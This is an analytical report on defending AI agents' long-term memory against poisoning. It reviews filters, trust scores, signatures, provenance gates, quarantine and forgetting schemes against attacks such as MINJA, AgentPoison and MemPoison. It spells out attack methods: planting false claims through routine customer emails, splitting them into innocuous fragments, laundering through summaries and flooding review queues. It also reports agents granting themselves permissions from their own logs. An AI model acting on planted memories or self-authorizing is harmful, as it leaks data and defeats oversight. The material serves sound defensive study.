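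The obvious response is to make identities harder to replace. Friedman and Resnick consider an entry fee, but one high enough to deter rich cheats would keep out poor honest people. They prefer a trusted body that gives each person one permanent pseudonym per community, using cryptography so that even the body can't tell which pseudonym belongs to whom. In their model, this restores almost full cooperation.

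Companies use rougher methods. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company may respond to a serious violation by banning the user's other accounts and trying to stop the person from opening new ones. Isak and Dressman's detector fails if an attacker spreads the work over several accounts, so they suggest linking accounts through payment methods, devices or IP addresses. These links make it harder for an attacker to start again, but they also spread the effects of a mistaken record to more accounts.

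### When the record is about the wrong person

A family may share an account, a laptop and a bank card, so a teenager's experiment could make the agent suspicious of his mother. Similarly, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if a business using OpenAI's models doesn't give each end user a separate identifier, suspicious activity can make the whole organisation temporarily lose access. With identifiers, OpenAI can restrict only the user responsible.

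An attacker could exploit this by getting someone else blamed. The woman with the parcel story might send hacking requests through the shop's chat window in the hope of getting the shop cut off. Someone who took over a customer's account, as the hackers did on Instagram, could leave the real owner with a record of attacks. An attacker could also email hostile text to a person whose assistant reads the inbox, and a careless system might attribute it to that person. These cases are hypothetical, but the planted attack records that made a guard refuse honest requests show that the basic method can work. Provenance would help with the email but not with the stolen account, because those hostile messages do come from the owner's login.

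Some people look like attackers only because of their work or circumstances. A security tester asks about break-ins every day, a novelist writes a swindler's dialogue, and someone seeking help may quote an abuser's threats word for word. OpenAI acknowledges that people discuss violence in fictional and personal contexts and that automated systems may miss their intent, so trained staff assess flagged accounts. It also runs programmes that give verified security researchers wider access, but a novelist has no equivalent way to prove what she does.

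Counting alarms won't distinguish these people from attackers. The earlier calculation assumed that an honest customer's alarms were independent accidents. Suppose instead that one honest customer in 100 sets off alarms as often as an attacker does, while the overall rate for honest customers stays at 5%. Three alarms then mean a 9% chance that the customer is an attacker, rather than 80%, because these honest customers outnumber attackers ten to one. More alarms barely raise that chance.

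### Do stored facts about people leak into other answers?

Even a correct record could do harm if the agent applies it too widely. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants can ignore memories about a user that are irrelevant to the question. In 200 of its 500 cases, memories from one part of a person's life are irrelevant to a question about another. In another 200, a stored belief might bias an answer that should be objective. In the remaining 100, the memory is useful. Each case puts 4 to 16 memories into the model's context. A judge model checks three separate answers for inappropriate influence from the memories, and the case counts as a failure if any answer shows it.

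The median failure rate across 18 models was 53% for irrelevant memories and 97.8% for stored beliefs. For irrelevant memories, individual models' rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a Qwen model. Some models also applied the user's own traits to other people mentioned in the question.

These figures overstate the everyday risk. The researchers searched for cases that made models fail and scored each case by the worst of three answers, which raises the rate further. For a model that failed 53% of cases, the failure rate per answer could be from 18% to 53%. Most of the models also date from 2025.

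PersistBench contains no attackers, stored suspicions or agents with tools, so applying its results to the shop is an inference. If a memory about someone's schooling can affect an answer about her health, a memory that she once lied might affect how an agent handles her refund. The effect could be stronger than in the benchmark, because notes asking for rigour readily made agents find fault with sound arguments. It could also be weaker if the record states exactly when it applies. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without its safety summaries, which is some evidence that narrow notes needn't make unrelated answers worse.

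It is difficult to filter out irrelevant memories without losing useful ones. When Pulipaka and colleagues let through only memories whose similarity to the question was at least 60%, irrelevant memories stopped causing failures. But failures on the useful-memory cases rose from 20% to 97%, because the filter removed the useful memories too. A shop that filtered its warnings this strictly would probably hide many of them when they were needed.

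### Can the customer have the record erased?

In the European Union, the customer might be able to make the shop delete what it holds about her. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person, and the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that this can include opinions and assessments. "Account 4417 pretended to be fraud team" is personal data if the shop can link the account to a customer. A record of the tactic probably isn't personal data if it can't be traced back to her.

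Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure, but only on certain grounds. A customer can use it if the shop no longer needs the data for its original purpose, if the shop processed the data unlawfully, or if she objects and the shop has no overriding legitimate reason to continue. Security isn't among the article's exceptions, so the shop would have to argue that none of the grounds applies, because it still needs the record and its interest in preventing fraud outweighs her objection. The regulation's preamble supports this argument by recognising fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests, within limits.

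Two of the listed exceptions could also matter, because they let the shop keep data that it needs for a legal claim or to meet a legal obligation. If the agent had handed over the address, for example, Article 33 would require the shop to document the breach, though the document might not need to name the woman. Article 18 also provides something close to a legal form of quarantine. If she disputes the accuracy of the record, she can demand that the shop store it without otherwise using it, with a few exceptions, until the shop has checked it.

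The regulation sets no fixed period after which it stops being necessary to keep a suspicion on record. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone, which might cover a ban from an important service but probably not an extra identity check. It is also unclear how far the duty to erase a record extends to a rule that the agent derived from it. Finding every copy is a separate difficulty for the shop.

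### Expiry, appeal and narrow scope

Expiry corrects mistakes that nobody has noticed. OpenAI's restrictions on suspicious cybersecurity activity normally last seven days, so a tester flagged by mistake usually loses only a week, but an attacker can also wait a week. Magnet's list has the opposite problem, because nothing ever comes off it. A web developer who keeps one account for years will eventually obtain login forms, email code and hosting instructions, which are also parts of a phishing kit.

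An appeal can correct a mistake sooner, but only if the person knows about the mistake, and a customer whom the agent has quietly begun to distrust has no decision to appeal. People do notice when their accounts disappear, and Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* directs banned users to a form. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3% of the number of appeals. The low figure could mean that most of the bans were right or that reviewers seldom change their minds.

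The agent shouldn't judge appeals itself, because an appeal can be part of the attack. Some of Azarafrooz's simulated attackers end by claiming that the earlier sessions were an authorised security drill and asking the detector to withdraw its alert. A human reviewer who can check that claim outside the conversation is much harder to fool.

A mistaken flag does less harm if its effect is narrow, even when nobody notices the mistake. The shop could use the flag on account 4417 only to trigger an identity check when that customer asks about someone else's order. She could still track her own parcels and get refunds. But if the check takes only a minute, the shop could require it from everyone who asks about someone else's order, and would then hardly need to remember her. A record about a person is most useful when no single request would justify a check, as with the customer who asked her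 three questions on three different days.

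## Can hostile content be kept out of memory or held in quarantine?

Suppose the woman with the sister's parcel emails again, this time without asking for anything. She complains about a late delivery and mentions in passing that the shop's fraud team prove who they are by quoting a ticket number. If the support agent saves that as a fact about how the shop works, the next person to quote a ticket number may get somebody's address.

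The shop has several chances to stop this record before it does harm.

| Check | What it examines | What it decides | What gets past it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content filter | The wording of a new record | Whether to store, edit, hold or reject it | False statements in ordinary language |
| Trust score | A model's rating of the record, sometimes adjusted for age | Whether the rating is high enough to store or retrieve it | Anything the model finds convincing |
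| Provenance tag | Who or what wrote the record, and from which source | How much the record may influence | Hostile text that arrives by a trusted route |
| Quarantine | Records that another check flagged | Whether to release them, after a review | Records that no check flagged |
| Check at retrieval | The records about to enter the context | Which of them the agent gets to read | A lone record that looks relevant |

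### Filters that read the text

Agent Memory Guard is free software from OWASP, an organisation known for its lists of common security flaws. It screens everything an agent writes to memory or reads from it. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026), its detectors look for typical prompt-injection phrases, passwords and personal data, changes to protected fields, and records of unusual size. It also keeps a digital fingerprint of fields that should never change, such as a user's ID, to detect tampering.

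For each finding, a policy file determines whether the software allows the record, redacts the sensitive part, quarantines the record, or blocks it. OWASP's sample policy blocks injection phrases and changes to protected fields, redacts secrets, and quarantines only records of unusual size. The software also takes snapshots, so an operator can restore the memory to an earlier state.

In the project's own benchmark, the guard caught 37 of 40 attacks and flagged none of 15 harmless records. Fifteen records are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a guard that wrongly flagged 18% of harmless records would still flag none of 15 about one time in 20. The project's leader calls the current detectors "a first layer", and some are easy to evade by encoding the text differently.

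The email about ticket numbers wouldn't need encoding, because it contains no command, password or protected field. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) used records like this to test the filter in Aegis, a memory system that Karunanidhi helped build. The filter catches 83% of indirect prompt injections. Karunanidhi added 360 plainly worded false statements to LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. One was that the user had 15 Spotify playlists, when the real number was 20.

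The filter rejected none of the 360 records. They made up only 1.2% of the memory, but the agent's accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. Karunanidhi points out that to reject them, the filter would need to know how many playlists the user has, and then the memory would be unnecessary. A filter could do somewhat better by comparing each new record with those already stored, but only if the memory already holds the right answer.

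### Scoring how far to trust a record

Honest records can themselves hinder an attack. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* with MINJA, the query-only attack, again trying to make a health-records agent use the wrong patient's data. They tried 50 wordings of the false claim, first with an empty memory and then with six honest records in it. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

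| Model | Empty memory, 3 records retrieved | Six honest records, 3 retrieved | 5 retrieved | 10 retrieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 7% | 20% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 0% | 13% | 27% |

Only two of the six honest records concerned the targeted patient. With GPT-4o-mini, they took places in the context that false records would otherwise have filled. When the agent retrieved more records, both fit. In the last two columns, the attacker sent four queries instead of two, but the extra queries alone made no clear difference.

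Sunil and colleagues expect real hospital systems, with millions of records, to be much harder to poison. This is probably too optimistic, because only records that could be retrieved for the same question provide any protection. Almost 99% of the memory in Karunanidhi's test was honest, and the false statements still did great damage because their wording matched the questions. The shop might likewise have thousands of notes about parcels and none that contradict the claim about ticket numbers. Sunil and colleagues also tested only one pair of patients and two small, older models.

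The next defense tried against MINJA uses trust scores. A guard model rates each new record from 0 to 1, based on whether its code looks safe, whether it is relevant and whether its answer is correct. Further checks lower the score for dangerous code or known poisoning phrases. The system stores only records with high scores and lowers those scores as the records age. At retrieval, it ignores any record whose score has fallen below a threshold.

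The researchers sent 101 attack queries to each of two versions of the system. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 records that reached this stage, including harmless ones, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 of 151 records, 54 of them attacks, and gave all 82 a perfect score.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that the threshold needs careful calibration. In the Gemini run, though, no threshold would have separated the stored attacks from the stored honest records, because they all scored 1.0. Everything the system rejected scored 0.4 or less. Ageing can't separate them either, since it lowers the scores of old honest records too. The scores seem to have measured how convincing a record was, and the attacks came with plausible reasons. This happened even though the system had the correct answers to check against, which a deployed agent usually wouldn't have.

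Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, found a similar trade-off when three models rated stored items for maliciousness from 0 to 100. With a very strict threshold, 4% of attacks succeeded but only a third of legitimate actions went through. The strictest threshold that allowed every legitimate action also let 26% of attacks succeed.

### Records that look harmless one at a time

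Some hostile records give a filter little to find when they arrive. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, built 1,227 test cases at three levels:

- Level 1 is a single record that is openly harmful, such as a claim that the company's production system has moved to the attacker's web address.
- Level 2 is a set of plausible records that do harm only together. Over three conversations, the attacker mentions that there are two deployment environments, that the new one is faster, and where to find it.
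- Level 3 is a record that has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as a rule to copy an outside address on the end-of-month financial report.

The researchers tested ten models with several kinds of memory. The table shows how often the agent gave the response the attacker wanted.

| Defence | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Consistency check when writing | 5% | 23% | 28% |
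| Language-model judge when writing | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Sunil and colleagues' memory trust scores | 8% | 30% | 37% |
| Ranking by source reliability at retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% |
| Combination of writing and retrieval checks | 4% | 12% | 14% |

Gao and colleagues argue that checks at writing have a structural blind spot, because they judge a record before anyone knows what the agent will later combine it with or use it for. To test this, they removed records from the agent's context and measured how much its response changed. If *r* is the original response, $r_{-i}$ the response without record *i*, and *d* the difference between two responses, the influence of one record and the interaction between two are

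$$\Delta_i=d(r,r_{-i}),\qquad \Omega_{ij}=\Delta_i+\Delta_j-d(r,r_{-ij})$$

Suppose an attack needs both records, and *d* is 1 when the attack fails completely. Removing either record gives *d* = 1, and so does removing both, so the interaction is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. For two records that work independently, the interaction is 0. The average at level 2 was 0.18, so the fragments depended on each other to some extent.

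The evidence for a blind spot is weaker at level 3. The language-model judge cut the success of level 3 attacks by 75%, about the same as at level 1 (73%). This might be expected, since a rule to copy an outsider on financial reports looks suspicious as soon as somebody writes it. More level 3 attacks still got through, partly because they worked more often to begin with. At level 2, the judge and the consistency check each cut success by only about 57%.

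The woman could split her claim in the same way. She might mention in one email that the fraud team gives every case a ticket number, and in another that a staff member quoted one when he called. To catch this, the shop would have to check each new record together with the related ones it already holds.

### What a signature proves

A provenance check tests where a record came from without judging its text. In Sharma's *SMSR* (2026), a server signs each record the agent writes, using a secret key and the record's content, session and time. The agent can retrieve only records with a valid signature. Someone who breaks into the database and adds a record can't sign it without the key. In tests with a fictional company's policies, signatures cut the success rate of such attacks from 93–100% to zero.

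The signature guarantees that the record came through the agent's normal writing process and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't protect against a customer who gets the agent to write something false, because the server will sign that too. Attackers who went through the normal writing process still succeeded 93–100% of the time when signatures were the only defense.

Sharma therefore adds a vote. For each question, the system retrieves 20 signed records, picks five at random and generates an answer from them. It does this five times. A judge model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the most common label wins. If *t* of the *m* retrieved records are hostile, the chance that a sample of *k* contains none of them is

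$$p_{\text{clean}}=\binom{m-t}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

With one hostile record among 20, this is 0.75, so each sample has a 25% chance of containing it. The attacker needs at least three such samples out of five, which happens with probability

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,0.25^{\,i}\,0.75^{\,5-i}\approx 0.104$$

The certified bound is therefore 10.4% for one hostile record, 40.2% for two and 68.4% for three. In 450 trials with one hostile record, the attack succeeded 8% of the time. When attackers got the agent to write the record through ordinary queries, the defence cut their success rate from 65% to 5%.

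The bound assumes that the shop knows the maximum number of hostile records among those retrieved, and that there are 20 signed records to retrieve. If the pool has only 11 records and one is hostile, the bound rises to 41.5%. The bound also assumes that a sample without hostile records never produces a malicious answer, and that ties don't go to the attacker. The proof doesn't count ties, such as two malicious labels, two correct ones and one "neither".

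The biggest assumption is probably that the judge would work for the shop. Each test scenario came with the right answer and the attacker's answer, and the judge presumably relied on them. The shop wouldn't have those answers for a live question, and if it did, it could check the memory against them directly.

The vote takes ten model calls per question instead of one, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%. Changing the secret key also makes all earlier memories unusable. Sharma's own version of A-MemGuard, the defence that compares the reasoning from different memories, did slightly better on the same test (3.8%) but has no certified bound.

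### Authority that a summary can't raise

Louck's design, TMA-NM, restricts what a record can cause, not whether the agent may store it. A monitor outside the model labels each record by the channel it arrived through and ignores any claims the record contains about itself. A record from the user or a trusted tool can authorise an action. The agent's own notes can inform an action, while outside content, such as a web page, can't authorise one.

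An attacker might try to get around the labels by laundering, which means hiding where a record came from. Louck describes three ways to do it:

- The agent summarises a hostile web page in its own words, so the result looks like the agent's own note.
- A trusted tool repeats the attacker's text, so the text looks like trusted output.
- The attacker plants several records that agree, so the claim looks well supported.

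In TMA-NM, anything that the agent or a tool derives from untrusted content stays untrusted, and agreement among untrusted records counts for nothing. If *D(x)* is the authority of a record *x* and τ is any of these laundering steps, the design requires

$$D(\tau(x))\sqsubseteq D(x)$$

where ⊑ means "no higher than". A summary of the woman's email would have no more authority than the email, however official it sounded.

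Before the agent takes a consequential action, such as a payment, a gate checks where the important value, such as the payee, came from. If it came from untrusted memory, the gate requires either confirmation from two independent trusted sources or the user's approval of that exact action. The approval works only once and covers the amount and the payee, so nobody can change them afterwards.

Louck tested the design on eight models. Without a defence, the agents carried out the attacker's action in 84% of direct attacks and 68% of laundered ones. A system that tracked which records came from which others stopped every direct attack, but 47% of the laundered ones still worked. None succeeded against TMA-NM, which also stopped all of Louck's reproductions of four published attacks, including MemoryGraft and Trojan Hippo.

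The zeros are less impressive than they look, because they largely follow from the design. The main benchmark gives the gate the correct origin of every record, and the gate then applies a fixed rule. The experiments show that the rule works when the labels are right, but not how often a real system would label records correctly. The competing defences were also Louck's own simplified versions.

Louck backs the design with a formal proof. A program checked all 3,270 reachable states of a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions, and found none in which an untrusted record authorised an action without the required confirmation. Louck extends the result to any number of records and sessions, partly by computer and partly by hand.

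The guarantee depends on correct labels, a secure way for the user to give approval, and trusted sources that are independent of each other. In a small test, an attacker who controlled one trusted source never succeeded, but one who controlled two independent sources succeeded 67% of the time. The system must also track which record a value came from, which is difficult if the model combines several records to produce it. The guarantee covers only actions, so a false memory can still bias what the agent tells people.

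Louck treats the user as trusted, but a support agent's user is the customer, who may be the attacker. The shop would have to limit each customer's authority to her own account. A gate that checks only values might also miss the claim about ticket numbers, which changes what the agent accepts as proof of identity but contains no payee or address. One solution would be to treat "identity confirmed" as a value that only the shop's login system can set.

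TMA-NM allowed every legitimate action that had two trusted confirmations. It asked the user to approve every legitimate action that relied on unconfirmed outside information. Louck doesn't know how often these requests would occur in practice. If they were constant, people might start approving them without reading them.

Other work suggests that the labels need protection whenever an agent rewrites its memory. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) found that condensing memories can preserve a claim but lose the record of who had the authority to make it. Predicting and storing that information substantially reduced the resulting errors. Rewriting also doesn't reliably remove hostile content. *MemPoison* (2026), an attack paper separate from Gao and colleagues' benchmark of the same name, found that carefully written records can survive merging and updating.

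An agent can mistake its own actions for permission. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), researchers fed an agent's action log back into its history for three rounds. The model that writes the memories created 171 permission records based only on the agent's own log lines, compared with 4 in a control. Unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points, but legitimate ones fell 14 points below the control.

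A genuine, correctly labeled message can still mislead an agent. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) points out that binding a record to its origin doesn't stop a system from replaying, reordering or omitting a user's messages. If a customer writes "cancel the order" and then "no, keep it", an agent that remembers only the first message will wrongly cancel the order, even though its record of who sent the message is correct.

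### Checking again at retrieval

Like MEMBRANE, Aegis uses provenance to rank records at retrieval, but it adds a weighted trust term to the similarity score instead of multiplying the score by a weight. An untrusted record outranks a trusted one if its advantage in similarity is large enough:

$$w_{\text{sim}}\,\Delta_{\text{sim}}>w_{\text{trust}}\,\Delta_{\text{trust}}$$

With the original weights, a false statement needed an advantage of 0.175 to overcome the ranking. Karunanidhi's false statements had gained 0.32 by resembling the questions, so the ranking made no detectable difference. Stronger weights raised the required advantage to about 0.54, and accuracy then recovered from 32% to 70% in a test where most untrusted records were harmless.

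But the stronger weights also shut out useful records. When the correct answers themselves came from untrusted sources, none reached the agent for any of 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. This would be a serious problem for a support agent, which gets much of the information it needs from customers' emails. Karunanidhi suggests reserving a limited number of places for untrusted records but hasn't built this. An attacker could presumably still compete for those places.

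*MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) checks for signs that several retrieved records belong to one attack. It measures the share of record pairs written close together in time, how much the records' writers overlap, and the share of records from the same session or other context. In one example, the agent retrieves four records, three of them written by one writer within four seconds in the same session. Three of the six possible pairs are close in time (0.5), the four records have only two writers (0.5), and three of the four share a session (0.75). The system flags the batch without reading the text. If the pattern is less clear, a language model judges each record.

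MemShield caught 99% of coordinated attacks, compared with 38% for the judge alone. When attackers varied the writers, times and contexts, it caught only 47%. It isn't meant to catch a lone hostile record, such as the email about ticket numbers.

It also flagged 9.6% of harmless batches. *MemShield*, a conference abstract by Deshmukh and Das, gives a bound of about 8.2% for the judge, but not for the metadata check. The rate could be higher for the shop, because an honest customer with a long complaint may leave several records in one session.

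### What quarantine costs

Quarantine has little downside when the agent has recognised an attack. The shop knows the four messages about the sister's parcel were hostile, so it loses little by keeping them from the agent. Doubtful records take more work, because someone has to review them and many will turn out to be harmless.

Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, shows that false alarms can far outnumber real attacks. The paper's detector flags agents that read from memory and then send an email, as they would when a poisoned memory makes them leak data. Agents also do this routinely in normal work, and the detector flagged 25–58% of harmless cases across 13 models. If 1% of cases are attacks, at most one alert in 26 is real. Checking the recipient didn't solve the problem, because that check flagged all 129 legitimate emails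 to people outside the company. Leong recommended the detector as a first filter in an earlier version of the paper but has since withdrawn that recommendation.

Leong studied alerts about emails, but a queue of suspect memories would have the same problem. If each review took two minutes, the shop's staff would spend most of an hour finding one hostile record. Meanwhile, the agent couldn't use the other 25 records. One of them might be a customer's note that parcels must go to the side gate, which the agent would need before the courier left.

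An attacker can make this worse by flooding the queue. Suppose the shop can review 200 records a day and ordinary false alarms produce 150. An attacker who adds 100 suspicious messages a day makes the backlog grow by 50 a day. After ten days, 500 records are waiting, and a new one takes two and a half days to reach a reviewer.

The shop then has to decide what to do with records that nobody has reviewed. Deleting them lets the attacker make the agent forget useful things, while releasing them lets hostile records into memory. Sharma suggests limiting how much each user can write and automatically rejecting near-duplicates. These measures would help against a lazy attacker, but a determined one could open more accounts and reword the messages. Reviewers could also save time by deciding on all the records from one source together, and metadata like MemShield's could help group them.

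For many doubtful records, a label like Louck's may work better than quarantine. The agent could still read the note about the side gate and mention it to the courier, but it couldn't use an unverified email to change a delivery address or issue a refund. The shop's reviewers could then check only the few records that need more authority. But the shop would have to accept that some false records will affect what the agent says.

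### A known source can still be wrong

Provenance tags are practical because a system can assign them without knowing whether a record is true. For the same reason, as Karunanidhi notes, an untrusted record may be accurate and a trusted one may be wrong. If the shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, the old rule in the agent's memory still has a valid signature and comes from the shop's own system. A customer's email about her new address may be correct even though it has no authority.

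The woman's claim might be true, since the fraud team may use ticket numbers or may have used them until last year. A provenance tag can show the shop that the claim came from a customer's email, but someone would have to ask the fraud team whether it is right.

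## How can an agent forget harmful memories and keep useful ones?

If nobody asks the fraud team, the claim about ticket numbers will stay in the support agent's memory among thousands of legitimate notes. The shop could still remove it without checking whether it is true, by deleting records that are old, have never helped with a task, or look suspicious. It could also wait until something goes wrong and trace the harm back to a record. These methods differ in which legitimate records they delete and which malicious ones they miss.

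### Forgetting by age

The simplest rule is expiry. In the earlier example, an agent stored a planted record with probability 0.95 and acted on it in 10% of later sessions, so the chance of at least one harmful act in 20 sessions was about 0.83. If the system deletes every record after five sessions, the chance falls to

$$0.95\times(1-0.9^5)\approx 0.39$$

This again assumes that sessions are independent. If a few agents follow the record every time and the rest never do, expiry doesn't change the chance that any harm occurs, but it cuts the number of times those few agents follow it from 20 to five.

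Expiry deletes records regardless of their content, so it removes even those left by attacks that nobody noticed. It also deletes useful records, such as a customer's note about leaving parcels at the side gate.

Some memory systems lose planted text even when no deadline is set for deleting it, but an operator can't count on this. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the attack that otherwise persisted in Letta had no effect on later tasks when the researchers first filled Letta's memory with about 50 harmless conversations. The memory's other contents mattered more than the age of the planted text.

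Instead of a fixed deadline, a system can let records fade. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose a design called SSGM, which puts a layer of checks between an agent and its memory store. One check uses a Weibull decay function, which they take from earlier work by Huang and colleagues:

$$w(\Delta\tau)=\exp\left(-\left(\frac{\Delta\tau}{\eta}\right)^{\kappa}\right)$$

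Here Δτ is the time since the agent last successfully retrieved the record. The scale η sets how long fading takes, and the shape κ sets whether most of it happens early or late. The system stops using a record once its weight *w* falls below a threshold. The table shows the effect of κ when η is 30 days and the threshold is 0.2 (both values are invented).

| κ | Weight after 10 days | After 30 days | After 60 days | Falls below 0.2 after |
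| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 78 days |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 48 days |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.0003 | 35 days |

A high κ suits information that stays correct for a known period, such as a sale price. A low κ suits a memory store where most records soon become useless but the rest stay relevant for months.

The clock restarts at each successful retrieval, which is a security weakness. A planted claim that matches common requests would keep being renewed, while a legitimate note about a rare emergency would fade. Counting from the date of writing would fix this, but then frequently used legitimate records would expire too, and any copy the agent had made of the planted claim would expire later than the original. SSGM is only a design, and Lam and colleagues ran no experiments on it.

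An agent can also use both age and trust to decide what to forget. The trust system that Sunil and colleagues tested includes a clean-up step for old entries with low trust scores. This step would have done little in their Gemini run, where every stored attack started with a perfect trust score.

### Forgetting what hasn't been useful

Deleting records based on their usefulness should keep the good ones that expiry would delete. In tests without an attacker, Xiong and colleagues found that storing records selectively and later deleting the unhelpful ones raised their agents' performance by an average of 10 percentage points over simpler policies.

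Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *FSFM*, add a penalty for danger. Their system gives each record a score and deletes the lowest-scoring ones when memory exceeds its limit:

$$\text{score}=0.4\,Q+0.3\,B+0.2\,T+0.1\,S$$

*Q* is the quality of the content and *B* its value to the business, each from 0 to 3. *T* runs from 0 to 2 and depends on how recently and how often the agent used the record. *S* is −10 for dangerous content and −2 for sensitive personal data.

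They tested this on two sets of real conversations from a customer assistant at China Mobile, a telephone company, with about 444,000 records from one province and 434,000 from all 31. They added 1,000 dangerous records to each set and limited memory to 70% of its full size. The system deleted all the dangerous records and answered queries faster.

This is weak evidence about memory poisoning, because the dangerous records were things like hate speech and descriptions of violence from a public dataset that had already labelled them as harmful. The email about ticket numbers would probably get no penalty.

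The system also lost about 30% of the records classed as important while keeping over 99% of the generic ones. Gu and colleagues call this a trade-off, but a system that ranks records by importance should have lost the generic ones first.

The formula could also forget a harmless record before a dangerous one, because these weights reduce the danger penalty from 10 points to one. A dangerous record with top marks for everything else would score 1.5, while a harmless record of little value would score between 0.7 and 1.1 and be forgotten first. The paper also gives an unweighted version, in which the full 10-point penalty would give dangerous records the lowest scores.

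### Fading what looks suspicious

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, combine usefulness with a test for suspicious records. Their system, DREAM, gives every record a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and multiplies its similarity score by that weight at retrieval. Between tasks, it repeats the following cycle:

1. It adds a little random noise to each record's embedding *v*, which produces a slightly different embedding $\tilde v$. The text stays the same.
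2. It computes a stability score *R* from three terms. One is the cosine similarity between $\tilde v$ and *v*. Another is higher when $\tilde v$ is closer to *v* than to the average of all embeddings in memory. The last, $\exp(2(\cos(\tilde v,v)-1))$, is meant to measure whether the record's meaning holds together.
3. It flags records whose *R* is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the average. A flag raises the record's suspicion score *s*, up to a maximum of 1. Without a flag, *s* halves.
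4. It restores some weight to records that pass the test and have a usefulness score *c* above 0.5. All other records fade.

The fading follows

$$w(t+1)=w(t)\,e^{-\lambda},\qquad \lambda=\lambda_0(1+ks)(1-c)$$

where λ₀ is the basic rate of decay and *k* sets how much suspicion speeds it up. Suppose λ₀ = 0.1, *k* = 9 and a record has the maximum suspicion, *s* = 1. With no proven usefulness (*c* = 0), λ is 0.1 × 10 × 1 = 1, and after three cycles the weight has fallen from 1 to $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05. With *c* = 0.9, λ is only 0.1, and the weight after three cycles is still 0.74.

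If both records have a similarity of 0.95 to a request, the faded one scores 0.05, so almost any honest record will outrank it. The useful one scores 0.70, so it will still outrank an honest record with a similarity of 0.6.

DREAM takes less computation because it doesn't need a language model to judge the records. In a test with ten requests, it took less than half as long as A-MemGuard, the defence that compares the reasoning from several memories, and used 38% fewer tokens. The table compares the two defences for agents running on GPT-5.4-mini. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by accuracy on ordinary requests.

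| Attack and task | No defence | A-MemGuard | DREAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentPoison, health records (eICU) | 100% / 71% | 65% / 74% | 2% / 85% |
| AgentPoison, health records (MIMIC-III) | 100% / 55% | 12% / 54% | 0% / 62% |
| AgentPoison, general questions | 60% / 26% | 7% / 47% | 0% / 61% |
| MINJA, health records (eICU) | 91% / 70% | 14% / 58% | 2% / 77% |
| MINJA, health records (MIMIC-III) | 63% / 44% | 0% / 42% | 0% / 49% |
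| MINJA, general questions | 91% / 29% | 69% / 20% | 12% / 58% |

DREAM did at least as well as A-MemGuard in every row, but it wasn't always the best method. On general questions under MINJA, a language model that simply screened the retrieved memories stopped every attack. With a different retriever, DREAM was less accurate than A-MemGuard on general questions under AgentPoison (37% versus 47%).

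It is also unclear why the noise test works. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so how far it tends to turn an embedding depends on the embedding's length, not its meaning. The supposed measure of meaning is calculated from that same turn, so the test can detect only embeddings with an unusual length or an unusual position relative to the average. MINJA's records are paired with questions that look like other users' questions, so there is no obvious reason for them to stand out.

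The results varied erratically with the settings. On the eICU health records, AgentPoison succeeded 2% of the time with λ₀ at 0.6, 99% at 0.7 and 0.8, and less than 1% at 0.9. The tests planted only four hostile records by default, so the defence may catch all of them or none. On general questions, the attack failed completely even with λ₀ at zero, when no record can fade, so something other than forgetting probably affected that result. A shop would have to tune DREAM on its own memory, without a set of known attacks to test it against.

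Liu and colleagues' method compares each record with the average, so it depends on their assumption that most memories are honest. If most records were hostile, the honest ones could look unusual. Another problem is that the threshold is relative. If the stability scores follow a bell curve, about 21% of records will fall below it in any cycle, even when there has been no attack.

Even an honest record that passes the noise test fades unless it has proved useful. With the settings for health records, a record that nobody has needed yet would lose 98% of its weight over ten cycles. The note about the side gate might fade before the customer's next order.

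### Can an attacker earn usefulness?

DREAM's usefulness score comes from the agent's success at tasks. After each task, the system divides the credit among the records it retrieved, with a larger share *a* for closer matches, and updates each record's score:

$$c_{\text{new}}=\delta\,c_{\text{old}}+(1-\delta)\,a\,U$$

*U* measures how well the task went, from 0 to 1, and δ controls how slowly the score changes. If the agent always retrieves four records that match equally well, each gets a quarter of the credit. Even if every task succeeds, each record's score settles at 0.25, which is too low to regain weight. To get above 0.5, a record must regularly match requests much better than the others retrieved with it, and attackers already write their records to do that.

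A hostile record can also help tasks succeed. Suppose a caller claims to be from the fraud team, quotes a ticket number and gets an address. If the shop counts the conversation as solved, it credits the false claim with that success.

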